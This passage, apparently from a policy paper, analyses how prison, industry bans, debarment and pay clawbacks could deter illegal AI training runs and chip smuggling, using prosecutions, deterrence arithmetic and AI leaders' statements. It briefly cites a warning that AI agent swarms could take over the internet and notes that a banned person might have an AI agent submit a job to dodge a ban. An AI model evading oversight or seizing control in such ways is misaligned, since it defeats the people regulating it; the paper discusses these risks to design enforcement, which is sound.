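| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | Export violations, smuggling and money laundering | 400 chips shipped; two more shipments stopped | Charged | About 13 months to charges |
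| Zheng, Kelly and English | Conspiracy to smuggle and break export controls | Failed orders for 1,250 servers, the first worth $170 million | Arrested | About 34 months to arrest |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun | Conspiracy to break export controls | $2.5 billion of servers | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges | Charged March 2026 |
| Southern California resident | Conspiracy | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Pleaded guilty | Plea in January 2026 |
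| Linwei Ding | Trade-secret theft and economic espionage | 1,255 Google documents | One year less a day for theft; acquitted of espionage; appealing | About 52 months to sentence |

Liaw is the only person in the table who helped lead a major American technology company. Yuan was a chief executive, but of a subsidiary. Most of the others ran small businesses or brokered deals. Nobody in the table ran one of the Chinese companies that wanted the chips, even though those companies paid for the smuggling.

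Garrett found that in corporate settlements, prosecutors mostly charge middle managers and rarely a chief executive. They charge the head of the business more often in smuggling cases, but only because the businesses are so small. The owner of a five-person export company places the orders and signs the shipping papers. The head of an AI company with thousands of employees would probably do neither, so the number of business owners in these cases is weak evidence that prosecutors could convict the leaders of a large developer.

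### Actual and maximum sentences

Trade-secret cases give the best evidence of actual sentences because most of the chip cases are newer. Ding's seven remaining counts carried up to ten years each. Courts rarely add up the maximums when the counts stem from one theft, so ten years is a fairer comparison than 70. Ding received about one year.

Two cases that did not involve AI chips suggest that his sentence was low but not extraordinary. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who became an Uber executive, pleaded guilty to one count of stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car program. The judge sentenced him to 18 months and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of his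 prison term. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who is not the defendant in the Texas case, received 46 months for stealing technology that detects missile launches, the U.S. Department of Justice reports. He had transferred more than 3,600 files and pleaded guilty to one count.

Ding received less prison time than either man, although he went to trial, which usually leads to a longer sentence. One likely reason is that his theft did less visible damage. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone. A court might show similar leniency after an illegal training run if the company deleted the model before anyone used it. A legislature that considers the training itself dangerous could therefore tell judges not to reduce a sentence just because no harm followed.

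The gap between actual and maximum sentences matters for smugglers, who are motivated by money and so fit Becker's theory fairly well. Suppose a broker expects to make $3 million on an order and sees a 10 percent chance of prison. A two-year sentence would deter the broker only if they would pay more than $15 million to avoid each year in prison. At the ten-year maximum for smuggling, that threshold falls to $3 million.

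Press releases give the maximum penalty, so some brokers may expect much longer sentences than courts will impose. This could strengthen deterrence for a while, but defense lawyers will learn the actual sentences as the cases finish.

### Whether smuggling has fallen

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Its median estimate was 140,000 chips, which would have cost $4.2 billion at an assumed price of $30,000 each. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months, a rate of about $4 billion a year.

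The two figures are close, but they do not show that smuggling was steady, because the think tank estimated the whole trade, including unobserved smuggling, while the newspaper reported a minimum. Almost all the American prosecutions came later, so neither figure could show their effect.

Hsu's $160 million is about 4 percent of one year's smuggling at the median estimate. The $2.5 billion of servers in the alleged Supermicro scheme would make up about 30 percent of two years' smuggling if all of them went to China. Servers cost more than the chips inside them, so the true share would be somewhat lower. Even so, one successful prosecution of a large supplier could reduce smuggling more than a dozen cases against small brokers, unless other suppliers quickly replaced it.

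Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Nvidia has an interest in playing down smuggling because evidence of it encourages Congress to restrict the company's sales. His admission is therefore good evidence that smuggling continues. Huang also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

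Even a clear fall in smuggling would be hard to attribute to the prosecutions. Once Chinese companies can buy H200 chips legally, they have less reason to pay a smuggler for them. The government has also been spending more on detection. Congress gave the Commerce Department's export control bureau an additional $44 million, and the administration has asked for a 2027 budget that would double the bureau's workforce. Gerut quotes the lawyer David Rybicki as saying that most investigations take years, which means that many people who smuggled chips in 2025 may not yet know whether they will be charged.

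Better detection could probably do more against chip smuggling than longer prison sentences, because it also stops shipments. The seller who refused the order for 750 servers kept the chips in them out of China without anyone going to prison.

### Why a compute breach would be harder to prove

Chip smugglers move physical objects that investigators can seize. In Operation Gatekeeper, investigators seized more than $50 million of chips. Their evidence also included false shipping papers and the account of an undercover agent who had seen workers relabeling the goods, according to CyberScoop. By contrast, an illegal training run may leave only logs and model files, both held by the company that broke the law.

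The forbidden act is also simpler than in a compute case, where jurors might have to choose between two honest estimates of total compute. The Commerce Department uses a chip's technical performance to define whether that model needs an export license, so jurors do not have to calculate anything.

Smugglers also have to lie to move the goods, and lies such as a fake brand name on a chip help to prove willfulness, which export law requires for a criminal conviction. Staff can exceed a compute limit without deceiving anyone, since they may openly disagree with the regulator about how to count compute or never add up the total across stages.

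The groups in these cases are also small. Kelly, Zheng and English allegedly discussed buyers, prices and fake paperwork in one chat, so prosecutors could read what each knew. By contrast, the three teams in the earlier example of a split training run might never have discussed the total.

Ding's case was also easier because his employer was the victim. Google detected the copying, reported it and testified. Nvidia similarly says its own checks on customers have led to prosecutions. An AI developer that exceeded a compute limit, by contrast, would itself be a suspect.

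In the Supermicro case, prosecutors must prove what a senior leader of a large company knew about goods that officially went to a lawful customer. The trial is therefore a better guide to a compute prosecution than small exporters' guilty pleas, although the Supermicro prosecutors still have servers to trace and a co-defendant who has admitted guilt.

Smuggling also matters for compute limits, because anyone planning a secret training run needs chips that the regulator does not know about. $160 million would buy about 5,300 H100 chips at $30,000 each. Under the assumptions used in the earlier examples, these chips could exceed the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty in under six days, but would need about a year and a half to reach 10^26. The 400 older chips in the Florida case would take nearly eight months to reach 10^24.

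A compute law could make it a crime to move a large number of chips to an undeclared site, whether or not anyone had trained a model there. The model offense already covers moving a training run to hide its total compute, but prosecutors would first have to show that a run took place. If companies had to register their chips by serial number and declare each transfer, prosecutors could charge the person who signed a false declaration as soon as investigators found the chips somewhere else.

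## Penalties short of prison: debarment, industry bans and lost pay

Regulators can often take away a person's job, pay or right to run a company without proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt. An AI engineer could lose more from several years outside the industry than from a short prison sentence. An industry ban may deter better than prison if it comes quickly and is hard to evade.

The best-known penalty short of prison is debarment, which usually means a ban on holding government contracts. In American drug law, it means a ban on working in the drug industry.

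| Penalty | Who imposes it | What they must establish | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debarment from US government contracts | A federal agency | A conviction, or misconduct that is more likely than not | Usually up to 3 years |
| US export denial order | Commerce Department | A conviction for certain crimes | Up to 10 years from conviction |
| Temporary export denial order | Commerce Department | That a violation is imminent | 180 days, renewable |
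| US officer-and-director bar | Usually a federal court, at the SEC's request | Securities fraud and unfitness, more likely than not | Any length, including life |
| UK director disqualification | A court, or the director's own binding promise | Usually unfit conduct, more likely than not | Up to 15 years |
| US drug-industry debarment | Food and Drug Administration | Usually a conviction connected with drug regulation | Up to 5 years, or life for some felonies |
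| Exclusion from US health programs | Department of Health and Human Services | Usually a conviction connected with health care | Normally 3 years for a misdemeanor, at least 5 for the worst crimes |

Only some of these penalties can take effect sooner than a prison sentence, because a ban that depends on a conviction cannot begin until the criminal case ends.

### Bans on contracts and exports

Debarment is meant to protect the government's business interests, according to the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee's *Section 873 Report to Congress*. Federal rules forbid agencies to use it as punishment. In fiscal year 2025, the work of federal inspectors general led to 3,804 suspensions or debarments and 3,957 successful prosecutions, according to CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress*. *Suspension And Debarment* (Robbins, 2025) reports a narrower count of 258 exclusions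 by major agencies, down from 415 the year before. Agencies excluded small American firms far more often than large ones.

Debarment would have little effect on an engineer whose employer sells mainly to private customers, since the engineer could keep training models for those customers. A founder has more to fear, because a government agency may refuse to deal with a company whose leader it distrusts.

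Export denial orders would be a fitting penalty for chip smugglers. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas convicted Richard Shih of conspiring to export American goods illegally to Chinese companies, and gave him five years of probation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Denying Export Privileges* bars him until March 2035 from taking part in any transaction involving goods, software or technology exported under the bureau's rules. The bureau can extend the order to related people and companies to stop him from trading through them. But such an order would not keep an engineer from training a model in an American data center, because nothing has to leave the country.

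The Bureau of Industry and Security issued 29 orders denying export privileges after convictions in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Some orders take effect long after the conviction. PolicyRisk's *Arizona Man Barred from US Exports Over China Tech Leak* (2025) reports that Arthur Gau of Arizona received a four-year ban counted from his conviction in March 2022. But the bureau's *Order Denying Export Privileges* (2025) against him took effect on December 15, 2025, and ended on March 10, 2026, so it applied for only 85 days.

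A temporary denial order is faster because it does not require a conviction. The bureau issued one against Hans De Geetere and his company in August 2022 and let it expire six months later. An official later recommended dismissing their challenge because there was no longer an order to cancel, according to the Federal Register (2026). Such a dismissal would not decide whether the order was justified.

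### Bans on running a company

The SEC obtained 119 officer-and-director bars in fiscal 2025, according to JD Supra's *SEC FY 2025 Enforcement Results Reveal Changing Priorities*. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement actions dropped from 456 that year to 348 the next, so the number of bars may have fallen too.

A bar can take effect long before a prison sentence. In March 2018, Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, accepted a ten-year bar on serving as an officer or director of a public company, gave up voting control of Theranos and returned 18.9 million shares. She did not enter prison until May 2023. Such a bar would still let an executive run a private AI start-up, or work at a public company as a highly paid researcher with no say in its policy.

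British disqualification covers private companies too. The Insolvency Service (2026) disqualified 1,153 directors in the year to March 2026, for an average of 8.1 years, while its criminal cases led to 77 convictions, or about one for every 15 bans. But 773 of the bans involved abuse of pandemic support schemes, which bank records can often prove, and a dispute over how to count compute would probably take longer to resolve.

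A disqualified director can put a relative in charge on paper and keep making the decisions. That is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, but investigators first have to find out who is really running the company.

Little good evidence exists on how often banned people offend again. The closest is a 2019 study of American financial advisers by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, which found that advisers with a record of misconduct were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit more. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. Dismissal alone therefore often fails to keep offenders out of the industry, which is an argument for a ban that binds every employer.

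### *Friedman v. Sebelius*

In 2007 the drug company Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty to fraudulently marketing OxyContin as less addictive than other painkillers. Three of its executives, Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor as responsible corporate officers. They admitted that they had the authority to prevent or correct the fraud, but not that they had known about it. The judge sentenced each of them to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine, and ordered them to give up a total of about $34.5 million in pay.

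The Department of Health and Human Services then excluded them from federal health programs for 20 years. The D.C. Circuit explained in *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012) that exclusion effectively stops a person from working for any company that supplies those programs. The department cut the term to 15 years because the executives had helped law enforcement, and then to 12 because it lacked evidence that the mislabeled drug had harmed patients.

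The exclusion law required a "misdemeanor relating to fraud", and the executives argued that their crime did not qualify because they could be convicted without proof that they meant to deceive. The court disagreed, two to one, reasoning that the company they led had committed fraud and they had failed to stop it. The dissenting judge, Stephen Williams, thought the department had put almost no limit on the words "relating to". He found this especially troubling because the executives would lose careers they had spent their lives building.

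They also argued that the Constitution does not allow a career-ending penalty without proof of a guilty mind. The court replied that exclusion is not a criminal punishment, and that the government may refuse to deal with officers who failed to prevent a fraud against it. But it sent the 12-year term back to the department for a better explanation. The longest exclusion the department's appeals board had previously approved under the same provision was four years.

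A regulator might therefore be able to impose a long ban on the careless officer in clause 5 of the model offense, for whom American judges would probably accept no more than a year in prison. However, the court's reasoning would not fully cover an AI ban, because a person forbidden to train models for private customers loses much more than the government's business.

The department also excluded Purdue Frederick for 25 years, in a settlement that included a related company, Purdue Pharma, according to HHS OIG. Purdue Pharma continued to sell OxyContin and pleaded guilty to further federal crimes in 2020. A ban on a person still applies when that person changes jobs, whereas owners can move a business out of a banned company and into another.

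### Taking back pay

American rules on recovering executives' pay mostly concern inaccurate accounts. The SEC can make a chief executive and chief financial officer repay a year's bonuses and stock profits if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. Since 2023, companies listed on American exchanges have also had to recover excess bonuses from executives after a correction, even if nobody did anything wrong. Neither rule would usually apply to an illegal training run, because the company's accounts would still be accurate, and neither covers ordinary engineers.

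A company can also withhold or recover an executive's pay if its contracts allow it. After employees at Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's board canceled or took back about $69 million in pay from its chief executive, John Stumpf. In 2020 the banking regulator fined him $17.5 million and banned him from the industry for life. Prosecutors never charged him. The board acted only after the scandal became public, so the case is weak evidence that companies will punish their leaders unprompted.

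A company can cancel an employee's unvested shares, which it has promised but not yet handed over, and then quietly make up the loss with a later grant. A compute law could prevent this by requiring the company to give the canceled shares to the state and forbidding it to replace them.

### A ban on training large models

Drug-industry debarment is a good model for an AI ban. A person convicted of certain felonies connected with drug approval can never again work "in any capacity" for a company that has an approved drug or is seeking approval for one. A company that knowingly uses a debarred person faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

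An industry ban for AI could forbid someone to launch, approve or supervise a training run expected to use more than a tenth of the compute limit, or to hold an account on a large cluster. Employers and cloud providers would have to check a public list of banned people. Few organizations own clusters large enough for frontier training, so they could enforce this ban more easily than a ban on writing software. The ban would also take away the person's means of repeating the violation.

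The banned person might still borrow a colleague's account, give advice informally or have an AI agent submit the job. Individual accounts and the logs described earlier would expose some of this, but not the advice.

### A five-year ban or a year in prison

Suppose an engineer earns a $400,000 salary and receives $1 million in shares each year, and has $4 million in unvested shares. After an illegal run, the company dismisses the engineer and cancels the unvested shares.

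If the engineer spends a year in prison and then finds a similar AI job with a new grant of shares, the lost income is $1.4 million. If the engineer would also pay $600,000 to avoid the experience of prison, the year costs $2 million in total, the same as in the earlier whistleblower example. Under a five-year ban, the engineer can earn $400,000 a year in an ordinary software job but loses $1 million in shares each year.

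| | One year in prison | Five-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| Lost salary | $400,000 | None |
| Lost shares | $1 million | $5 million |
| Value of avoiding prison itself | $600,000 | None |
| Total cost | $2 million | $5 million |
| Assumed chance of the penalty | 10% | 40% |
| Expected cost | $200,000 | $2 million |

In this example, a $500,000 bonus for finishing the run would outweigh the threat of prison but not the threat of a ban. A 4 percent chance of the ban would deter as much as a 10 percent chance of prison.

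The result depends heavily on what work the engineer can get afterward. If a criminal record kept the engineer out of AI for three years after prison, the sentence would cost $5 million, as much as the ban, and the ban would deter better only because it was more likely to be imposed. If the banned engineer found an equally well-paid AI job abroad after a year, the ban would cost only about $1 million plus moving expenses.

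The speed of a penalty also matters. Linwei Ding was sentenced more than four years after he began copying Google's files. To someone who discounts future losses by 10 percent a year, a penalty four years away matters about 68 percent as much as an immediate one, compared with 91 percent for a penalty one year away. A regulator would have to work fast to get that advantage, since SEC fraud cases often take two years or more, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

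A legislature can authorize both industry bans and prison. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court let prosecutors charge bankers whom a regulator had already fined and banned over the same conduct.

### Fairness, employers abroad and safety work

The lower standard of proof makes bans more likely, including mistaken ones. Procedural protections can also be limited. The export bureau let Shih comment only in writing. HHS explains that a person excluded from health programs can challenge the grounds for the exclusion, and often its length, but not the underlying conviction. Bans can also be extremely long. The HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Sushil Aniruddh Sheth, M.D.* (2012) concerns a doctor whom the department excluded for 95 years.

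Better procedure would answer much of this objection. The law could let an AI regulator suspend someone for 60 days on strong evidence, but require it to persuade an independent judge to impose a longer ban. The law could also set a normal length for bans, as the health exclusion law does, and require reasons for exceeding it. Some delay is reasonable when a penalty could end a career.

Unlike a prison sentence, which keeps a person in the country until it ends, an industry ban could send an experienced researcher to a foreign competitor. The U.S. government can restrict its citizens' work overseas to some extent. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required Americans to get a license before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some Chinese companies took American employees off the work. That rule does not bind foreign engineers, who make up a large part of the AI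 workforce.

A ban could also remove someone who is good at making AI safe. The regulator could let a banned researcher test finished models under supervision but not train any. However, safety researchers often need to train models too, and a company might relabel ordinary development as safety work. The regulator should therefore approve each exception for a specific project and limit the compute that project can use.

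### When a ban deters better than prison

A ban is likely to deter better when the person's future income depends on access to large domestic computing clusters and the regulator can act within months. That describes many engineers and research managers, but it is less true of a founder who has already sold $500 million of shares or who can control the company through a loyal successor. For founders, a ban would also have to make them give up voting control, as Holmes did.

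Prison is still useful as the penalty for breaking an industry ban. A prosecutor could prove a breach with the notice of the ban and a log showing that the banned person launched a large run.

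## Whether prison deters people racing to build superintelligence

The earlier calculations measured a manager's gain from an illegal training run in money, such as $20 million in bonuses and stock. But some leaders of AI companies say they want to cure diseases, or to keep a worse rival from building superintelligence first, and they might accept five years in prison for either. The threat of prison therefore can't be relied on to stop a determined founder, though it is more likely to deter the engineers, investors and suppliers whose help the founder needs.

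### What AI leaders say is at stake

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also argues that refusing to build AI may leave it to authoritarian governments. His January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), predicts that humanity will soon hold "almost unimaginable power". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

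Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX also develops AI, doubts that anyone can stop the race. In 2023 he described the choice as being "a spectator or a participant" (Fortune, 2023). Two years later he said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would like to be there to see it (Fortune, 2025). In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, he said that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't" (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026, a partial transcript). He added that people probably shouldn't press a stop button if there were one, because the most likely result of AI is abundance for everyone. The next month he told employees that uncontrollable AI was inevitable and that his company had to build it before others did, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026).

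Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, writes in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026) that each American AI company believes it must build superintelligence first because only it would use the technology morally.

These leaders may be exaggerating how much they would sacrifice. They can tell an interviewer that the race is unstoppable without giving anything up, and optimism about AI helps sell shares. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observes that Musk's decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests". A founder who mainly wants wealth and fame should be easier to deter, because both are hard to enjoy in prison.

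### When the stakes look larger than any sentence

Suppose, though, that a founder believes the risk of human extinction will be one percentage point lower if their company wins the race. With about 8 billion people alive, that reduction would save an expected 80 million lives. Even a founder who valued a year of their own freedom as highly as 1,000 lives would break the law unless the sentence was longer than 80,000 years.

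The hope of curing diseases leads to similar numbers. Cancer, heart disease and other noncommunicable diseases kill more than 40 million people a year. Someone who thought an illegal run would bring cures forward by one month could believe it would save over 3 million lives.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, seems to have reasoned about risk in this way. His colleague Caroline Ellison testified that he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails if heads made it more than twice as good. He took billions of dollars from his customers even though fraud carried sentences of up to 20 years. But he may have expected to put the money back before anyone noticed, so the case does not show that he would have knowingly accepted prison.

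Musk's fatalism gives a founder only a weak reason to risk prison, because breaking the law saves nobody if someone else would build the same uncontrollable AI anyway. Amodei's view gives a stronger one, because he thinks the danger depends on who builds AI and how carefully they do it. However, he also writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it was possible to build AI safely, and he rejects rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

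### Punishment may come too late

The FBI arrested Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, in March 2024 (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). A judge sentenced him about 30 months later, enough time for fifteen of the 58-day training runs in the earlier example. In September 2026, Amodei worried that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about the pace, an AI project could succeed, or cause a disaster, before its leader's trial begins.

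Delaying punishment may not matter much in ordinary crime. In 2001 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Greg Pogarsky asked students how likely they would be to drive drunk under various conditions. The students responded to the certainty and severity of punishment but not to how soon it would come. A person building superintelligence has an unusual reason to care about delay, because success might make the punishment impossible to carry out.

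Some prosecutions are much faster. Bankman-Fried received his 25-year sentence in March 2024, about 15 months after his arrest. Three senior colleagues had pleaded guilty and testified against him.

### Pardons and protection by the state

Abdul Qadeer Khan's case shows how a government can protect someone whose work it values. In the 1970s he took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons. By then he was leading Pakistan's enrichment program. In 2004 he confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. He spent about five years under house arrest but never went to prison.

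American presidents can pardon anyone for a federal crime, even before trial. President Trump has recently granted clemency to several business leaders:

| Executive | Crime | Sentence | Clemency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trevor Milton, founder of the truck maker Nikola | Defrauding investors | 4 years | Pardoned in March 2025, before serving any of it |
| Changpeng Zhao, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance | Failing to maintain money-laundering controls | 4 months | Pardoned in October 2025, after serving it |
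| David Gentile, founder of the investment firm GPB Capital | Defrauding investors | 7 years | Released in November 2025, after less than two weeks |
| Tim Leiweke, co-founder of the venue company Oak View Group | Accused of rigging the bidding for a university arena | None | Pardoned in December 2025, before trial |

Milton and his wife had donated more than $1.8 million to Trump's reelection effort, and Trump said prosecutors had targeted Milton for supporting him. Most convicted executives never receive a pardon, so these four cases do not mean an ordinary manager can expect one. But the founder of a leading AI company would be at least as rich and well connected as the people in the table.

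A president might also see prosecution as bad for the country. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a third of American wealth is in stocks tied to AI. It also quotes Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, who compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. In late September Trump hosted AI leaders at the White House to agree on an accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not protect anyone from prosecution, but a government that wants its companies to press ahead may be reluctant to imprison their leaders.

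Legislatures can limit the effect of a presidential pardon. A president cannot pardon state crimes, so a state could create its own offense unless Congress had overridden state AI laws. A ban on working in the industry would probably still apply after a pardon if it did not depend on a conviction.

### Adding escape to the calculation

The basic formula compares the expected prison sentence with the gain from the violation. It needs another term, *r*, for the chance that success puts the offender beyond reach, whether through a pardon, state protection or sheer power:

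*p × (1 − r) × s × v > b*

In the earlier example, with a 50 percent chance of punishment, a five-year sentence and a $20 million gain, the break-even value of a year in prison was $8 million. If success has a 60 percent chance of putting the manager beyond punishment, the chance of punishment falls to 20 percent. The expected sentence then falls from two and a half years to one, and the break-even value of a year rises to $20 million. The legislature would have to raise the sentence to 12.5 years to bring that value back to $8 million.

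Faster trials would also help. If the chance of escape builds up steadily, 60 percent over Ding's 30 months is the same as about 31 percent a year. Over Bankman-Fried's 15 months, the chance would be 37 percent. That would lower the break-even value from $20 million to about $12.6 million.

A founder with $100 billion might give up a tenth of it to avoid a year in prison, which would make *v* $10 billion. An effective 20 percent chance of a five-year sentence equals one expected year in prison, so it would outweigh any gain below $10 billion. A very rich founder who only wants more money should therefore be fairly easy to deter, even with a good chance of a pardon. The formula fails for founders who would not give up their goal for any amount of money or freedom.

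### What punishment does to people with a cause

Criminologists have studied people who break the law for a cause, but mostly those who use violence. In 2005 Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero found that airline hijackings became less common after airports introduced metal detectors and police checks, and that fewer hijackers tried to reach Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime. But the measures had a significant effect only on hijackers without terrorist aims, such as those who wanted ransom or transport.

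Punishment can even make committed offenders more active. LaFree, Dugan and Raven Korte studied six British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. Only a large military operation in 1972 was followed by significantly fewer attacks, and the results for the others fitted a backlash better than deterrence. In 2012 Dugan and Erica Chenoweth found that Israeli repression of Palestinians was either unrelated to later terrorism or followed by more of it, while conciliatory actions were generally followed by less.

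AI founders run companies, own shares and have public reputations to protect, so they are not much like armed militants. Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, is a closer comparison, since its members broke the law without violence to prevent what they saw as a threat to civilization. They continued through thousands of arrests. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five of them to four or five years in prison for planning to block a motorway around London, and in March 2025 the group announced an end to its disruptive protests. It said it had won because the government had stopped issuing new oil and gas licenses. The long sentences may also have played a part, but one case is not enough to separate the two explanations.

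Nagin reviewed the wider research on deterrence in 2013 and concluded that the chance of getting caught deters crime far more consistently than the severity of the punishment, and that making long sentences longer adds little deterrence. The first conclusion applies almost entirely to the risk of arrest, rather than to what happens in court afterward.

Under a compute limit, detection can also stop a violation before it succeeds, an advantage that Nagin's work on ordinary criminals does not show. If a regulator discovers a 58-day training run on day 20 and shuts it down, the founder loses both the model and any protection that success would have brought. Even someone willing to go to prison for building superintelligence has little reason to risk prison for a run that will be stopped a third of the way through.

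### Ten people who all have to agree

No founder can train a frontier model alone. Suppose an illegal run has ten indispensable people, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing to take part or reporting it. The chance that all ten go along is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so the chance that at least one refuses or reports it is about 89 percent.

The threat of prison accounts for only part of the chance that someone refuses, because some people would refuse anyway. If each person had a 10 percent chance of refusing without the threat, the chance that at least one would refuse would already be 65 percent, and the threat would add 24 percentage points.

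The calculation also assumes independence, meaning that knowing one person's decision would not help predict the others'. This is unrealistic for colleagues who share beliefs and talk every day, particularly if the founder picked them for their loyalty. At the extreme, if all ten always made the same choice, the chance of a refusal would be 20 percent.

Team members' decisions to refuse are probably partly correlated. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the team trusts the founder, in which case each member has a 5 percent chance of refusing, and a 20 percent chance that the team has lost that trust, in which case each has an 80 percent chance. Each member's overall chance of refusing is still 20 percent, but the chance that at least one person on a team of ten refuses is about 52 percent, compared with 89 percent if they decided independently.

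AI may reduce the number of people needed to carry out an illegal training run. Axios reports that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. If an illegal run needed only three people and each decided independently whether to refuse, there would be a 49 percent chance that a refusal would stop or expose it. A law requiring several named people to approve each large run would keep the number of people needed from falling too far and give each approver a clear opportunity to refuse.

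### People who do not share the founder's motives

Most people outside the inner team have little reason to risk prison for the founder's vision. An investor may own shares in several AI companies and lose little if one of them obeys the law. A lawyer who knowingly helps a client commit a crime can lose the right to practice, and a technician at a cloud provider gets the same salary whether or not the customer builds superintelligence. For these people *b* is close to zero, so even a small chance of a short sentence could deter them.

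These people differ more in their power to stop the run than in their motives. The technician can stop it if the company rents its chips, but not if the company owns its data centers. Investors can replace an ordinary chief executive, but not Musk, who holds more than 80 percent of the voting shares in SpaceX, according to The Economist. A founder can also choose not to consult the lawyer. The threat of prison is most useful against outsiders whose active help the run needs, such as a cloud provider that has to keep tens of thousands of chips running.

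### A law that also stops the rivals

Many leaders say that they race because stopping alone would only hand victory to someone else. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Suppose a leader scores the possible outcomes like this:

| | The rival stops | The rival races |
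|---|---|---|
| **The leader stops** | 3 | 0 |
| **The leader races** | 4 | 2 |

Without a penalty, racing is always better for the leader. Suppose a legal penalty reduces the payoff from racing by 1.5 points, after allowing for the chance of escaping punishment. If the rival stops, the leader gets 3 points for stopping and 2.5 for racing, so stopping is better. If the rival races, the leader gets nothing for stopping and 0.5 for racing, so racing is still better. This threat of prison can therefore deter leaders only if they expect their rivals to obey the law. Only a penalty above 2 points would make stopping better in both cases.

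A binding law may be the best answer to the claim that nothing can deter people who fear a worse rival, because it restrains the rival too. Several AI company leaders have asked for something like it. In June Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation", as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he argued that companies could coordinate to develop AI more slowly and carefully without losing their commercial advantage. Altman said he agreed, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Seven weeks earlier, Musk had doubted that anyone should press a stop button.

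A leader who supports a law to slow rivals down may still break it once it passes, because it seems too strict or because he suspects that others are cheating. Amodei's November proposal includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but he still opposes a pause. An American law would also not cover the authoritarian states he most wants to stay ahead of.

### What laboratory staff did in 2026

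In July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing the automated development of AI, and says that competitive pressure stops companies and countries from slowing down alone. The number of signatures suggests that many employees would not accept every risk to stay in the race. But signing took little courage, since Amodei also signed and OpenAI helped shape the wording.

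Resigning can cost much more. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave. An illegal training run would need specialists like Coxon, and he accepted a guaranteed financial loss even though no law required him to stop.

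Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct but stayed in his own job (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon said that colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. A compute limit would give such people a law to cite if they refused to work on an illegal run.

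Shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join the independent evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. In October Bengio urged employees who truly prioritize safety to leave the leading companies, though he acknowledged that those who stay have better information and a better chance of bringing about change.

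If many people follow Bengio's advice, a company may lose talent it cannot replace, which would slow it down. But it would also lose the employees most likely to report a crime. In the ten-person example, suppose the company replaced everyone with loyal staff who each had a 2 percent chance of refusing or reporting. The chance that at least one would do so would fall from 89 to 18 percent. A compute limit would be easier to enforce if some worried employees stayed.

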